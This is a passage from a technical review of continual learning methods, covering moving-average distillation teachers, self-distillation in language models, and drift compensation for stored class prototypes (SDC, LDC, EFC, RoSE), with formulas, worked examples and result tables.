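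In one test, a much slower teacher preserved little without replay. Koh, Seo and colleagues (2023), in *Online Boundary-Free Continual Learning by Scheduled Data Prior*, trained a network on a CIFAR-10 stream of 50,000 images with one update per image. The states in their teacher were on average 10,000 updates old, a fifth of the stream. Without a buffer, final accuracy was 20.6% with the teacher and 19.3% without it. With a buffer of 500 images, the full method reached 76.3%.

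The missing replay images hurt in two ways. Koh and colleagues' loss could compare student and teacher only on incoming images, which are a poor guide to how the network behaves on old ones. The loss also matched features, so nothing kept the head aligned with the old classes. The features may have survived better than 20.6% suggests, but the experiment did not include a probe to check this.

### Accuracy with clear and blurred boundaries

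Michel and colleagues added their teacher to several replay methods and trained a full-size ResNet-18 from scratch in a single pass. The table gives final accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-100 with 5,000 stored images. In the blurred version, each task gradually gives way to the next, so images from neighbouring tasks mix during the transition. OCM, by Guo and colleagues, preserves as much information about each image as possible, and PCR compares images with a learned vector for each class.

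| Method | Clear boundaries: without / with teacher | Blurred boundaries: without / with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 38.1 / 52.1 | 39.1 / 51.8 |
| DER++ | 25.7 / 42.0 | 29.3 / 42.7 |
| ER-ACE | 39.6 / 48.7 | 40.1 / 50.4 |
| OCM | 41.9 / 51.2 | 38.1 / 51.4 |
| PCR | 45.3 / 54.4 | 46.0 / 54.9 |
| GSA | 45.9 / 56.2 | not tested |

Every method gained about 9 points or more from the teacher, and plain replay with the teacher scored higher than every method without it. ER-ACE gained less than plain replay and finished below it, perhaps because ER-ACE and the teacher both reduce the same disruption at a task switch. When task boundaries were clear, DER++ gained 16 points even though it already distils from stored logits, probably because the moving teacher's targets improve as the student does.

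The teacher helped most where a method relies on knowing the task boundaries. OCM needs these boundaries, so on the blurred streams Michel and colleagues had to guess them from the arrival of new classes. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 stored images, blurring lowered OCM's accuracy from 72.8% to 51.1%. With the moving teacher, accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 78.6%.

The gains were smaller or absent in some other tests. On ImageNet-100 (a subset of 100 ImageNet classes), with 10,000 stored images and clear boundaries, the teacher raised plain replay's accuracy from 36.7% to 44.9%, but OCM's only from 41.9% to 44.2%. When the boundaries were blurred, it lowered OCM's accuracy by 1 to 3 points, depending on the buffer size.

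The teacher's memory use also complicates the comparison on small images. By Koh and colleagues' figures, one copy of a ResNet-18 takes about 47 megabytes, as much as 15,000 CIFAR images. Replay with 1,000 images and a teacher reached 38.5% on CIFAR-100, about the same as plain replay with 5,000 images, but the teacher alone takes more memory than those 5,000 images. The teacher's size hardly matters for ImageNet-sized photographs, because 10,000 of them take about 1.5 gigabytes.

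### Less drift, and a better-aligned head

Michel and colleagues also measured how far the features of stored old images moved at each update. Adding the teacher made drift under plain replay lower and steadier throughout training. Drift also fell clearly for ER-ACE and GSA, but less clearly for DER++ and for DVC, a method that already trains the network to give similar features for different views of an image. With OCM, drift increased even though accuracy improved, so reduced drift cannot explain all of the gain in accuracy.

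A distillation loss on logits can slow feature drift because its gradient reaches the feature extractor through the head. When the classification loss moves a feature in a way that would change the class scores quickly, the distillation loss opposes that change. The drift measure used here includes changes in the length of the feature vectors, which Caccia and colleagues removed by scaling the vectors, so part of the fall in measured drift could reflect shorter vectors.

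Another test suggests that much of the benefit is in the head. With 1,000 stored images on CIFAR-100, Michel and colleagues compared the network's own accuracy with that of class prototypes computed from those images. The table gives both accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Head: without / with teacher | Prototypes: without / with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 23.0 / 38.5 | 29.0 / 31.5 |
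| DER++ | 22.8 / 32.1 | 26.6 / 28.7 |
| ER-ACE | 27.4 / 37.0 | 28.1 / 34.2 |
| OCM | 29.1 / 37.1 | 29.3 / 31.6 |
| GSA | 29.7 / 40.1 | 32.6 / 36.2 |

Under plain replay, the teacher raised the head's accuracy by 15.5 points and the prototypes' accuracy by only 2.5. Prototypes beat the head for every method without the teacher, a sign that the head was misaligned, but the head did better for every method once the teacher was added. Learning without Forgetting had a similar effect in the ImageNet experiments of Davari and colleagues. However, prototypes are a rougher test than a linear probe, especially with about ten stored images per class, so they may understate how much the features improved.

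With the teacher, accuracy on old CIFAR-100 tasks improved after the network had moved on to new ones. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on a task between the moment the network has just learned it and the end of the stream. With 5,000 stored images, the teacher raised it from −16.7 to about +8 points for plain replay and from −5 to +14 for OCM. This measure can favor a method that learns each task more slowly at first, because it has more room to improve later. On ImageNet-100, plain replay still lost 1.3 points with the teacher, compared with 17.5 without it.

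### SDP: giving less weight to the recent past

Koh and colleagues had already used a moving teacher in Scheduled Data Prior (SDP), a method for streams without task boundaries. They argued that a student has not yet forgotten what it learned recently, so the teacher should draw more on the somewhat older past. A plain running average gives the current state the largest weight. SDP keeps two averages, a fast one $\bar\theta_a$ with rate $a$ and a slow one $\bar\theta_b$ with rate $b$, and combines them:

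$$\theta_{\text{SDP}}=\frac{a}{a-b}\,\bar\theta_b-\frac{b}{a-b}\,\bar\theta_a.$$

Subtracting some of the fast average removes the most recent states. Counting the current state as $k=1$, the state at position $k$ has the weight

$$w_k=\frac{ab}{a-b}\Big[(1-b)^{k-1}-(1-a)^{k-1}\Big],$$

which is zero for the current state, rises to a peak and then falls off. The average age is $1/a+1/b$ updates. For an average of 10,000 and the spread that Koh and colleagues chose, $a$ is about 0.00068 and $b$ about 0.00012. The teacher is then 1.21 times the slow average minus 0.21 times the fast one, and the states with the greatest weight are about 3,100 updates old.

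The distillation loss is the squared distance between the student's and the teacher's features. SDP weights this loss by the average probability that the teacher assigns to the correct class, so a poor teacher early in the stream has little influence, which grows as the teacher improves. SDP also scales the distillation loss so that its gradient with respect to the features is as large as that of the classification loss.

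Koh and colleagues tested SDP on streams in which each class gradually becomes common and then rare again. On CIFAR-10 it finished at 76.3%, compared with 65.2% for CLIB, the best of the competing replay methods. Its lead over CLIB was the same on CIFAR-100 (54.9% to 43.8%) but smaller on full ImageNet (33.9% to 31.6%). When CIFAR-100 was split into five tasks with sudden switches between them, SDP reached 50.3%, compared with 39.9% for plain replay.

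A comparison of teachers on the CIFAR-10 stream only modestly supports the special schedule. All versions used the same balanced buffer, trained only on stored images, and omitted the automatic weighting.

| Source of the distillation targets | Accuracy averaged over the stream (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| Copies saved periodically | 63.4 | 65.7 |
| Logits stored in the buffer | 59.8 | 58.9 |
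| Features stored in the buffer | 61.6 | 58.8 |
| Plain running average | 63.8 | 66.6 |
| SDP's combination of two averages | 64.0 | 69.5 |

Distilling from stored targets did worse than not distilling at all, as DER++ often does in a single pass. SDP's final accuracy was 2.9 points higher than the plain running average's, but the standard deviations over three runs were 1.8 and 3.3 points. Over the whole stream, the two methods' accuracy was almost the same. Automatic weighting made a larger difference, raising SDP's final accuracy from 69.5% to 76.3%, but it lowered final accuracy by a point on a CIFAR-100 stream where the classes returned periodically.

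Michel and colleagues criticise SDP for requiring a lot of computation and for depending on the network's architecture, since it works on features. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, SDP added to plain replay reached 28.5%, 35.2% and 41.2% with the three buffer sizes, 10 to 11 points below momentum distillation. Part of that gap comes from momentum distillation's second view and final averaging, but even with one view and no averaging, their student was 6 to 7 points ahead of SDP. Much of the remaining difference may be because matching logits also trains the head, while SDP's feature loss does not.

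The paper's claim that SDP lowers the accuracy of GSA holds for three of the four datasets. The exception is ImageNet-100, where SDP raised GSA's accuracy from 40.2% to 51.4% with 10,000 stored images, close to the 52.4% that momentum distillation reached. With plain replay on the blurred version of that dataset, however, SDP lowered accuracy from 31.4% to about 5%.

A moving teacher can be a second network instead of an average. *Improving Plasticity in Online Continual Learning via Collaborative Learning* (2024) trains two networks on the same stream and has them teach each other.

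### Self-distillation in language models

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) compares three choices of teacher for fine-tuning language models: a frozen model, a running average of the student, and the student itself. The student receives only a question $x$, while the teacher's prompt also includes an expert's answer $c$. The student generates a response, and at every token the loss compares the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities. The student thus learns to respond as it would if the expert's answer were in its prompt.

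After training on tool use with this method, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 70.6% of the test problems, compared with 63.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 42.9% before training. Its average on six general benchmarks fell only from 65.5% to 65.4%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 56.0%. When the model learned three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones. Training took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and the student copied phrases such as "Based on the text..." from a teacher that had been given a text.

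With the original model as a frozen teacher, training was stable but results were worse, because the teacher did not reflect what the student had learned. With the student's current weights as the teacher, small random changes in the probabilities fed back into the targets and grew until training diverged. A running average of the student's weights gave stable training and the best results. Shenfeld and colleagues tried averaging rates between 0.01 and 0.05, which correspond to half-lives of 69 and 14 updates.

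Unlike in an online image stream, the model starts with extensive pretraining, makes up to four passes over the new data and uses no replay buffer. The teacher is also the source of the new skill, because its prompt contains the answer, whereas in momentum distillation on images the student learns new classes from labels and the teacher slows the change. This difference also explains why using the student as its own teacher can be harmful. In the image method, a teacher with the student's current weights would give identical outputs on the same view, so the distillation term would vanish. The language model's teacher and student receive different prompts, so the loss keeps changing the student even when their weights are the same.

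Results differ in other experiments on the best schedule. *It Takes Two* (2026), which trains models to handle private information appropriately, also found that a frozen teacher became stale, that the student was unstable as its own teacher, and that a running average worked best. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), every way of refreshing the teacher beat a frozen one, including copying the student at every step. By contrast, *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a frozen teacher gave the best balance of safety and general ability, and that a running average with a rate of 0.05 led to collapse. Its aim was to extend the model's existing safeguards to other languages, so the teacher did not need to improve.

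Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, examined the question more closely with a related method whose teacher has feedback in its prompt. No single averaging rate was best for every kind of training. They suspected that a fast average causes problems because the target changes at every step, so they tried copying the student into the teacher every ten steps and holding the teacher fixed in between. After training on mathematics, the average score on five benchmarks was 72.9% with this schedule, 71.9% with a frozen teacher and 65.3% with a running average at a rate of 0.05. A partial refresh of 40% every ten steps renews the teacher about as much as that running average does, but it scored 71.8%, which suggests that keeping the target steady mattered more here than keeping it recent.

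Over a sequence of four tasks, however, both extremes performed poorly. With a rate of 0.05, performance collapsed to nearly zero after the third task. With a frozen teacher, accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 56.4% after the first task to 34.4% at the end, and accuracy on tool use ended at 9.9%, well below the original model's 48.9%. A reinforcement-learning method that rewards only complete answers learned mathematics less well at first but finished above the original model in every category. Wang and colleagues did not run their refresh schedule on this sequence, so its effect on forgetting across tasks is unknown.

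## Letting features move and correcting the stored class means

Distillation slows feature drift, whether the teacher is frozen or follows the student. A learner can also let the features move and then update whatever still relies on their old positions. Drift compensation does this for class prototypes, usually without keeping old images. Storing prototypes may be allowed where privacy law or medical confidentiality forbids storing the images.

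### Why an old class mean becomes wrong

A nearest-class-mean classifier, such as the one in iCaRL, assigns each image to the class with the nearest prototype. The prototype of class $c$ is the mean feature vector of its $n_c$ training images:

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}f(x_i).$$

A new class adds one vector and leaves the others unchanged. iCaRL can recompute its means from stored images after every task.

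A learner without old images cannot recompute its stored class means. When the feature extractor changes during the next task, the features of old-class images move but the stored means do not. *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) notes that predictions then lean towards the most recently trained classes. The means of those classes are still accurate, while the features of an old-class image may now be far from the stored mean of its class.

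### Semantic Drift Compensation

In *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*, Yu, Twardowski and colleagues (2020) used the movement of current images in feature space to estimate how far the means of old classes had moved. They trained the network with a triplet loss, which compares an image with a second image of the same class and a third of another class. The loss trains the features until the first image is closer to the second than to the third by at least a fixed margin.

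The learner passes each image $x_i$ of task $t$ through the network before and after training on the task. The difference between the two feature vectors is the image's drift vector, $\delta_i=f_t(x_i)-f_{t-1}(x_i)$. The estimated drift of an old class mean is a weighted average of these vectors:

$$\hat\Delta_c=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert f_{t-1}(x_i)-\mu_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

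Images whose features were close to the old mean before the task get the most weight, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Yu and colleagues scaled features to unit length and used a $\sigma$ of 0.3 on most datasets. After each task, the learner adds $\hat\Delta_c$ to the mean of each old class $c$.

Suppose an old class has its mean at (2, 1), $\sigma$ is 1, and the current task contains three images.

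| Image | Feature before the task | Distance from the old mean | Weight | Drift vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | 1 | 0.607 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 1) | 2 | 0.135 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (2, −2) | 3 | 0.011 | (−3, 0) |

The weighted average is (0.76, 0.18), so the corrected mean is (2.76, 1.18). A plain average of the three vectors would have been (−0.67, 0.33), which points the other way because of the distant third image. Now suppose that after the task, an image of the old class has its feature at (3, 1.2) and a new class has its mean at (3.5, 1.8). The image is 1.02 from the old mean and 0.78 from the new class's mean, so the classifier wrongly assigns it to the new class. With the corrected mean, the image is only 0.24 from its own class's mean, and the classifier gets it right.

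Yu and colleagues tested the correction on 200 bird species and 100 kinds of flower, with each dataset split into six tasks. They used a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it for 20 to 50 passes over each task. The table shows the average accuracy across all tasks, in per cent, after training on the last task.

| Training method | Birds: old means / corrected | Flowers: old means / corrected |
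|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 37.4 / 49.3 | 29.1 / 35.3 |
| Penalty on feature movement | 51.4 / 52.7 | 63.5 / 69.7 |
| EWC | 54.2 / 56.4 | 79.6 / 83.9 |
| MAS | 51.9 / 54.4 | 70.9 / 76.0 |
| Network frozen after the first task | 50.3 | 76.9 |

The correction helped in every case, most of all for fine-tuning on bird images. But fine-tuning with corrected means still did worse than a network that stopped learning after the first task. Combining the correction with EWC, which limits changes to the network, gave the best results. On CIFAR-100 and a subset of ImageNet, with half the classes in the first task, freezing the network after that task reached 46.3% and 50.5%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that methods without stored images did not significantly outperform freezing in this setting.

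### Learning a map between the two feature spaces

Semantic Drift Compensation (SDC) assumes that nearby features all shift by roughly the same vector. This assumption fails if training rotates or stretches the feature space. If every feature vector in the example doubles in length, the old mean should move from (2, 1) to (4, 2), but the weighted average of the three drift vectors puts it at (4.36, 2.76).

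Gomez-Villa, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation*, fitted a linear map $P$ from the old feature space to the new one. The fit uses the $N$ images of the current task, and the learner then applies the map to the old means:

$$\min_P\;\frac1N\sum_i\lVert P f_{t-1}(x_i)-f_t(x_i)\rVert^2,\qquad \mu_c\leftarrow P\mu_c.$$

In the doubling example, the map recovers the true mean exactly. Linear maps suit this purpose because the average of the mapped features equals the map of the average feature. If the features of every image in a class move according to a linear map, the class mean does too, which is not generally true of a curved map. In tests of Learnable Drift Compensation (LDC) on CIFAR-100, the linear map gave 45.4% and a two-layer network 43.7%, though the results are within a standard deviation of each other.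 Iscen and colleagues had already applied a learned map to stored features, but LDC needs only one vector per class and no labels to fit the map.

Before testing the map, Gomez-Villa and colleagues measured how much a perfect correction could help. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 in ten equal tasks with Learning without Forgetting (LwF) and followed its accuracy on the classes of the first two or three tasks. They compared classification using the old means, means recomputed from all the old training images, and a network trained on all tasks jointly. Recomputing the means recovered a large part of the accuracy lost with the old means. A second experiment, with a method that trains features without labels, gave the same result.

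They conclude that the network had forgotten very little of the features themselves. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because both training methods already limited drift and the test covered only the earliest classes. Hess and colleagues showed experimentally that a good score on such classes does not prove that the network retained the original features. For correcting prototypes, however, it is enough that the classes are separable, wherever the features came from.

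The next table gives final accuracy in percent after ten equal tasks. The network is trained from scratch, with many passes over each task. FeTrIL freezes the feature extractor after the first task.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeTrIL | 37.0 | 24.4 | 40.7 |
| LwF, old means | 40.5 | 28.6 | 44.0 |
| LwF with SDC | 40.6 | 29.5 | 42.6 |
| LwF with LDC | 45.4 | 34.2 | 51.4 |

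LDC added 5 to 7 points, while SDC made almost no difference. When the first task is small, the features keep changing a lot afterwards, and a local shift no longer describes the change well. The results were similar when Gomez-Villa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on 196 models of car. After ten tasks, accuracy was 53.4% with the old means, 53.3% with SDC and 62.9% with LDC, which this time used a two-layer network as the map.

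LDC did about as well as computing the class means from 20 stored images per class on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and slightly worse on ImageNet-100.

Because the map needs no labels, it also works when only some images have them. With labels for a quarter of CIFAR-100, LDC raised the accuracy of CaSSLe, a self-supervised method, from 23.6% to 35.0%. With four labelled images per class, LDC raised CaSSLe's accuracy by almost 8 points but lowered that of another method, PFR, from 20.5% to 18.6%.

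### Elastic Feature Consolidation: restricting some directions and correcting the means

*Elastic Feature Consolidation for Cold Start Exemplar-Free Incremental Learning* (Magistri, Trinci and colleagues, 2024) combined the correction with a selective penalty on drift. Its method, EFC, penalises feature movement mainly along the directions that affect the old predictions, whereas feature distillation penalises movement equally in every direction. EFC uses the head to find those directions.

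Let $w_k$ be the class vector of class $k$ and $p_k$ the probability that the network gives to that class for an image with feature vector $f$. Then

$$\log p_k=w_k\cdot f-\log\sum_j\exp(w_j\cdot f),\qquad \frac{\partial\log p_k}{\partial f}=w_k-\bar w,\qquad \bar w=\sum_j p_jw_j.$$

The gradient for class $k$ is its class vector minus the probability-weighted average of all class vectors. Multiplying each gradient by its own transpose and averaging over the classes gives a matrix for this image:

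$$E(f)=\sum_k p_k(w_k-\bar w)(w_k-\bar w)^{\top}=W^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)W.$$

Suppose the feature vector moves by $\Delta$. Then

$$\Delta^{\top}E(f)\,\Delta=\sum_k p_k\,(w_k\cdot\Delta-\bar w\cdot\Delta)^2.$$

Since $w_k\cdot\Delta$ is the change in the logit of class $k$, this expression is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by probability. It is zero when all logits change by the same amount, because the probabilities then stay the same. For small movements, half of this value approximates the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities. (The paper omits the factor of one half, which only rescales the penalty.)

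EFC averages $E(f)$ over the images of the latest task to get a single matrix $E$. With $m$ classes, the vectors $w_k-\bar w$ span at most $m-1$ directions, because their probability-weighted sum is zero. Ten classes therefore restrict at most nine of 512 directions, as in the earlier count for matching probabilities. The difference lies in the averaging. When the network is almost certain about an image, $E(f)$ is close to zero and matching that image's probabilities restricts its features very little. The averaged matrix applies the same restrictions to every image. The full penalty during task $t$ is

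$$L=\frac1N\sum_i\Delta_i^{\top}(\lambda E+\eta I)\,\Delta_i,\qquad \Delta_i=f_t(x_i)-f_{t-1}(x_i),$$

with $\lambda=10$ and $\eta=0.1$. The second term is a weak penalty in all directions, which keeps movements small enough for the approximation to hold.

Suppose two old classes have class vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and equal probabilities. A movement of (1, −1, 0) raises one logit and lowers the other, and its penalty is 10.2. A movement of (1, 1, 0) raises both logits equally, and its penalty is only 0.2. A movement of (0, 0, 5) is much longer than either of these, but it changes neither logit and its penalty is 2.5.

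To check the matrix $E$, Magistri and colleagues trained a network on three tasks and added random noise to its features. Noise along the directions that $E$ marks as important lowered accuracy on all three tasks, even though $E$ was computed only from images of the third. Noise along the other directions had no effect.

The features still move under this penalty, so EFC needs two more parts. One is a version of the asymmetric ER-ACE loss of Caccia and colleagues. Because EFC has no stored images to replay, it samples feature vectors from a Gaussian distribution around each old class mean and feeds them directly into the head.

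The other part corrects the old means after each task. It uses the SDC formula, but measures the distance between an image and a mean by $(f-\mu_c)^{\top}E\,(f-\mu_c)$. An image therefore counts as near an old class when the head gives similar predictions for the image's features and the class mean, even if the two vectors are far apart in directions that don't affect the predictions.

The table shows final accuracy in per cent. EFC and the other methods trained for up to 160 passes over each task. The LwF figures are lower than those reported by Gomez-Villa and colleagues because this version of LwF classifies with the head.

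| Benchmark | LwF | FeTrIL | EFC with old means | EFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 equal tasks | 32.8 | 34.9 | 39.3 | 43.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 equal tasks | 26.1 | 31.0 | 31.2 | 34.1 |
| ImageNet subset, 10 equal tasks | 37.7 | 36.2 | 40.0 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-100, half the classes first | 20.7 | 56.8 | 58.2 | 60.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, half the classes first | 24.0 | 45.7 | 48.2 | 50.4 |
| ImageNet subset, half the classes first | 21.9 | 63.6 | 66.9 | 68.9 |

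Correcting the means added 3 to 7 points with equally sized tasks and 2 to 3 points after a large first task, when the features drift less. The other ablation showed that the selective penalty depends on the asymmetric loss. With an ordinary loss over all classes, the network learned new tasks but forgot old ones. Replacing the selective penalty with feature distillation gave a result close to that of freezing the network.

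EFC stores no images, but it still uses substantial memory because it keeps a covariance matrix for each class, from which it draws random features. The matrix describes how the class's features spread around their mean. A 512 by 512 matrix takes about 1 megabyte, as much as 341 CIFAR images, and a CIFAR-100 class has only 500 training images. Storing only about 38 directions per class reduces this memory while preserving 99% of the spread and almost all of the accuracy. With ten equal tasks on CIFAR-100, one shared matrix per task gave slightly higher accuracy than one per class, at 45.3% compared with 43.6%.

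A likely reason is that EFC corrects only the means, so the old covariances are out of date. *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this while fine-tuning a pretrained transformer. It corrects the means with the SDC formula and adds a loss that keeps the spread of each current class the same under the old and new networks. *EFC++* (2025), the successor to EFC, first trains the feature extractor without the random features, then corrects the means and uses them to train the classifier.

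### Where the correction fails

*Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) describes these methods as variants of one procedure, which applies either a shift or a learned map to each stored mean. All of them use images from the current task to estimate how the old classes have moved, and none of those images may resemble the old classes.

The output of the SDC formula doesn't show this, because the formula divides by the sum of the weights. Suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.3 and the two nearest images are 1.0 and 1.2 away from an old mean, which is far for vectors of unit length. Their weights are only 0.0039 and 0.0003, but after the division the first image still determines 92% of the correction. A linear map has a similar weakness, since the current task may not constrain its behaviour in directions that matter only for an old class. Gomez-Villa and colleagues say this bias in the current data is why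 LDC falls short of the true means.

Several methods try to improve the reference images. Adversarial Drift Compensation (ADC), from 2024, alters current images until their old features lie close to an old mean, then measures how far the altered images' features move. *Continual Learning with Vision-Language Models via Semantic-Geometry Preservation* (2026) also uses altered images, and adds a reliability score that controls the correction for each class. *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) keeps a fixed set of unlabelled images and averages their features' movements, giving more weight to images that resemble the old class.

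Errors can also accumulate from task to task, as they can when a learner repeatedly translates stored features. Magistri and colleagues warn that on long sequences the stored means could end up far from the true ones. In Yu and colleagues' experiment on flowers, SDC raised the accuracy of fine-tuning by 14.8 points after three tasks but by only 6.2 after six. Lost features may explain part of that decline, since no correction can restore them. On birds, however, the gain was larger after six tasks than after three.

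### Correcting the means at test time

Images of old classes do come back when people use the network, although without labels. Lu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Forgotten Knowledge in Non-Exemplar Class Incremental Learning through Test-Time Semantic Evolution*, used such images to fit the map. Their method, RoSE, passes each test image through both the old and the new feature extractor and keeps the latest 3,000 pairs of feature vectors. If the rows of $Q_{\text{old}}$ and $Q_{\text{new}}$ hold these vectors, the least-squares map is

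$$P^{\top}=(Q_{\text{old}}^{\top}Q_{\text{old}})^{-1}Q_{\text{old}}^{\top}Q_{\text{new}}.$$

This formula gives the best linear map without repeated gradient steps. Until enough test images have arrived, RoSE makes up the shortfall with random vectors drawn around the old means.

The table shows final accuracy in per cent. For comparison, it includes FeCAM, which freezes the feature extractor after the first task and stores a covariance matrix for each class.

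| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 equal tasks | Tiny ImageNet, 10 equal tasks | ImageNet-100, 10 equal tasks | CIFAR-100, half the classes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeCAM | 33.8 | 23.2 | 43.0 | 62.1 |
| SDC | 41.4 | 27.2 | 32.9 | 34.4 |
| ADC | 46.5 | 32.3 | 47.6 | 44.1 |
| LDC | 45.5 | 35.0 | 50.9 | 44.8 |
| RoSE | 53.5 | 39.9 | 63.2 | 64.5 |

RoSE scored 5 to 12 points higher than the best other method when tasks were equal in size, but it had access to images of old classes that the other methods did not. Its training also includes a contrastive loss, so the map alone does not explain the gain. After a large first task, freezing the features beat SDC, ADC and LDC by more than 17 points.

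Lu and colleagues also compared the estimated drift of each old mean with its true drift after the last of ten CIFAR-100 tasks. The cosine similarity was around 0.35 for SDC, around 0.7 for ADC and LDC, and above 0.95 for almost all classes with RoSE. At a cosine of 0.7, the estimate is about 45 degrees off, and even a correction of the ideal length leaves 71% of the drift uncorrected. At 0.95, it leaves 31%. Gomez-Villa and colleagues had found LDC's means close to the true ones, but they compared the positions of the means rather than their drift, and the positions can be close even when the drift estimate is poor.

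The correction depends on which images people submit. When Lu and colleagues tested only 50 of the 100 classes, accuracy on those classes rose from 49.1% to 50.5%. Accuracy on the other 50, whose images had not contributed to the map, fell from 56.8% to 54.4%. RoSE also needs the old network at test time and takes 14 milliseconds per image, compared with 8 without the correction.

### Using measured drift to decide what to protect

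Drift differs from class to class, so a learner can also measure it and protect most strongly the classes that drift most. Kong, Oh and Shin (2026) did this in *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* for a network that sees the same classes in one style after another, such as clip art, paintings and sketches. They froze a pretrained network and trained only a small encoder on top of it.

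For each class in each style, the method stores two average vectors from the frozen network. One summarises the image regions to which the network attends most, and the other summarises the rest, such as background and texture. A predictor learns to infer the first from the second. To measure drift, the learner feeds the stored background vector through the current encoder and predictor and compares the result, $r$, with an anchor $a$, the position of the class just before the current style began:

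$$\delta=1-\cos(r,a).$$

The training loss penalises this drift, with more weight on classes and styles that have drifted further. The class prototype combines the averages from all styles, with less weight on those with high drift. The stored vectors come from a frozen network, so they don't go out of date. The learner can pass them through the current encoder at any time, so it doesn't need to estimate their movement from other images.

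On DomainNet, which has six styles and 345 classes, the full method reached 61.8% with 4.1 points of forgetting.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 61.8 | 4.1 |
| Equal protection for all classes and styles | 58.3 | 8.6 |
| Equal weights in the prototypes | 58.8 | 7.1 |
| No penalty on drift | 58.2 | 14.5 |

Measuring drift improved on uniform protection by 3.5 points and halved forgetting. On a benchmark for detecting generated images, with two classes and five sources, the difference was only 1 point. On DomainNet, DUCT, which adapts the pretrained network itself, did better than this method, reaching 66.4% with the same forgetting. New classes never arrive in this setting, so the results provide little evidence about class-incremental learning.

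### What a single-pass stream would change

Nearly all these experiments train task by task, with many passes over each task and a clear point to apply the correction. Computing drift vectors requires the features of the same image before and after a stretch of training. On a single-pass stream, the image is usually no longer available by the time training has changed the network. The learner would have to keep some recent images and a copy of the old feature extractor, and it would need a rule for when to apply the correction.

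Correcting the stored means more often leaves less drift to correct each time, but errors accumulate over more corrections. If each correction is off by the same distance in a random direction, the total error grows with the square root of the number of corrections, reaching 3 times a single error after nine corrections and about 7 times after 50. The means themselves are also less reliable, because a learner that averages the features of a class as its images arrive combines vectors from many states of the network.

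Fitting a full linear map is also harder. For 512 features, the map has 262,144 entries, and the data determine it fully only if there are at least 512 images. A CIFAR-100 task in the usual ten-task split has 5,000 images, but a small set of recent images may have fewer than 512. *DuoCL* (2026), an online method that updates its feature extractor only periodically, addresses this by fitting the map on retained samples with regularised least squares, which discourages large changes to the feature space when there are few images. It then applies the map to the running statistics from which it computes its classifier. A learner that can retain samples of every old class can more simply recompute the means from them, as iCaRL does.

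The closest test to a single pass comes from text search, where a system stores a vector for every document and compares each query's vector with them. *Query Drift Compensation* (Goswami, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a pretrained text model on five datasets in turn, with one pass over each. After the model learns a new dataset, its query vectors no longer match the document vectors that the old model produced. To correct this, the method averaged the drift of the current training queries into a single vector per task, and subtracted the accumulated drift from each query's vector before searching an older collection.

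| Method | Average score for ranking the top ten results (maximum 100) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.4 |
| Fine-tuning, with new vectors for all documents | 50.1 |
| Fine-tuning with drift correction | 53.5 |
| Feature distillation | 50.8 |
| Feature distillation with drift correction | 54.1 |
| Joint training on all five datasets | 54.1 |

One shift per task was enough here to match joint training, and estimating 20 separate shifts improved scores by at most 0.7 points. This setting was much easier than an online image stream because the model was already well trained, most datasets supplied over 100,000 training pairs, and the system knew which collection each query belonged to.

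## Holding features still: the measured cost for new tasks

Unlike drift compensation, distillation resists changes to old features, which can make a network less able to learn new tasks. In August 2026, Si and Qin measured this effect by anchoring old features more and more strongly while keeping the rest of the training the same.

### Retention with and without drift

Si and Qin trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes, divided into 20 tasks of five classes, with up to 60 passes over each task. After every task, they ran the same held-out images from the first task through the network and compared their features with those recorded earlier. They replaced batch normalisation with a method that normalises each image separately, because changes in the stored batch statistics would have distorted the drift measurements.

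The experiment compared four training methods, with ten networks for each. With plain training, the networks learned each new task but quickly forgot the earlier ones. EWC, with a very strong penalty on weight changes, left the features almost unchanged, but the networks learned later tasks poorly. Networks trained with replay retained old tasks best and kept learning new ones, although the features of the first task moved steadily further from their starting point. LwF retained old tasks better than plain training but less well than replay, and its features drifted at an intermediate rate.

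*Learning continually with representational drift* had predicted much of this pattern. According to the paper, methods that freeze parts of a network or penalise weight changes should suppress drift, while replay and output distillation should allow it because they constrain only the network's outputs.

Under replay, accuracy held up partly because the features moved together. In the upper three of the network's four stages, CKA between the features before and after a single task was 0.87 to 0.97. After 19 further tasks it was still about 0.68 to 0.80, although the individual feature vectors had changed substantially. Much of the drift therefore resembled a rotation of the whole feature space, which leaves the classes as far apart as before. In the stage nearest the input, CKA was only about 0.64 even between neighbouring tasks, and it varied widely between networks.

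### Anchoring the first task

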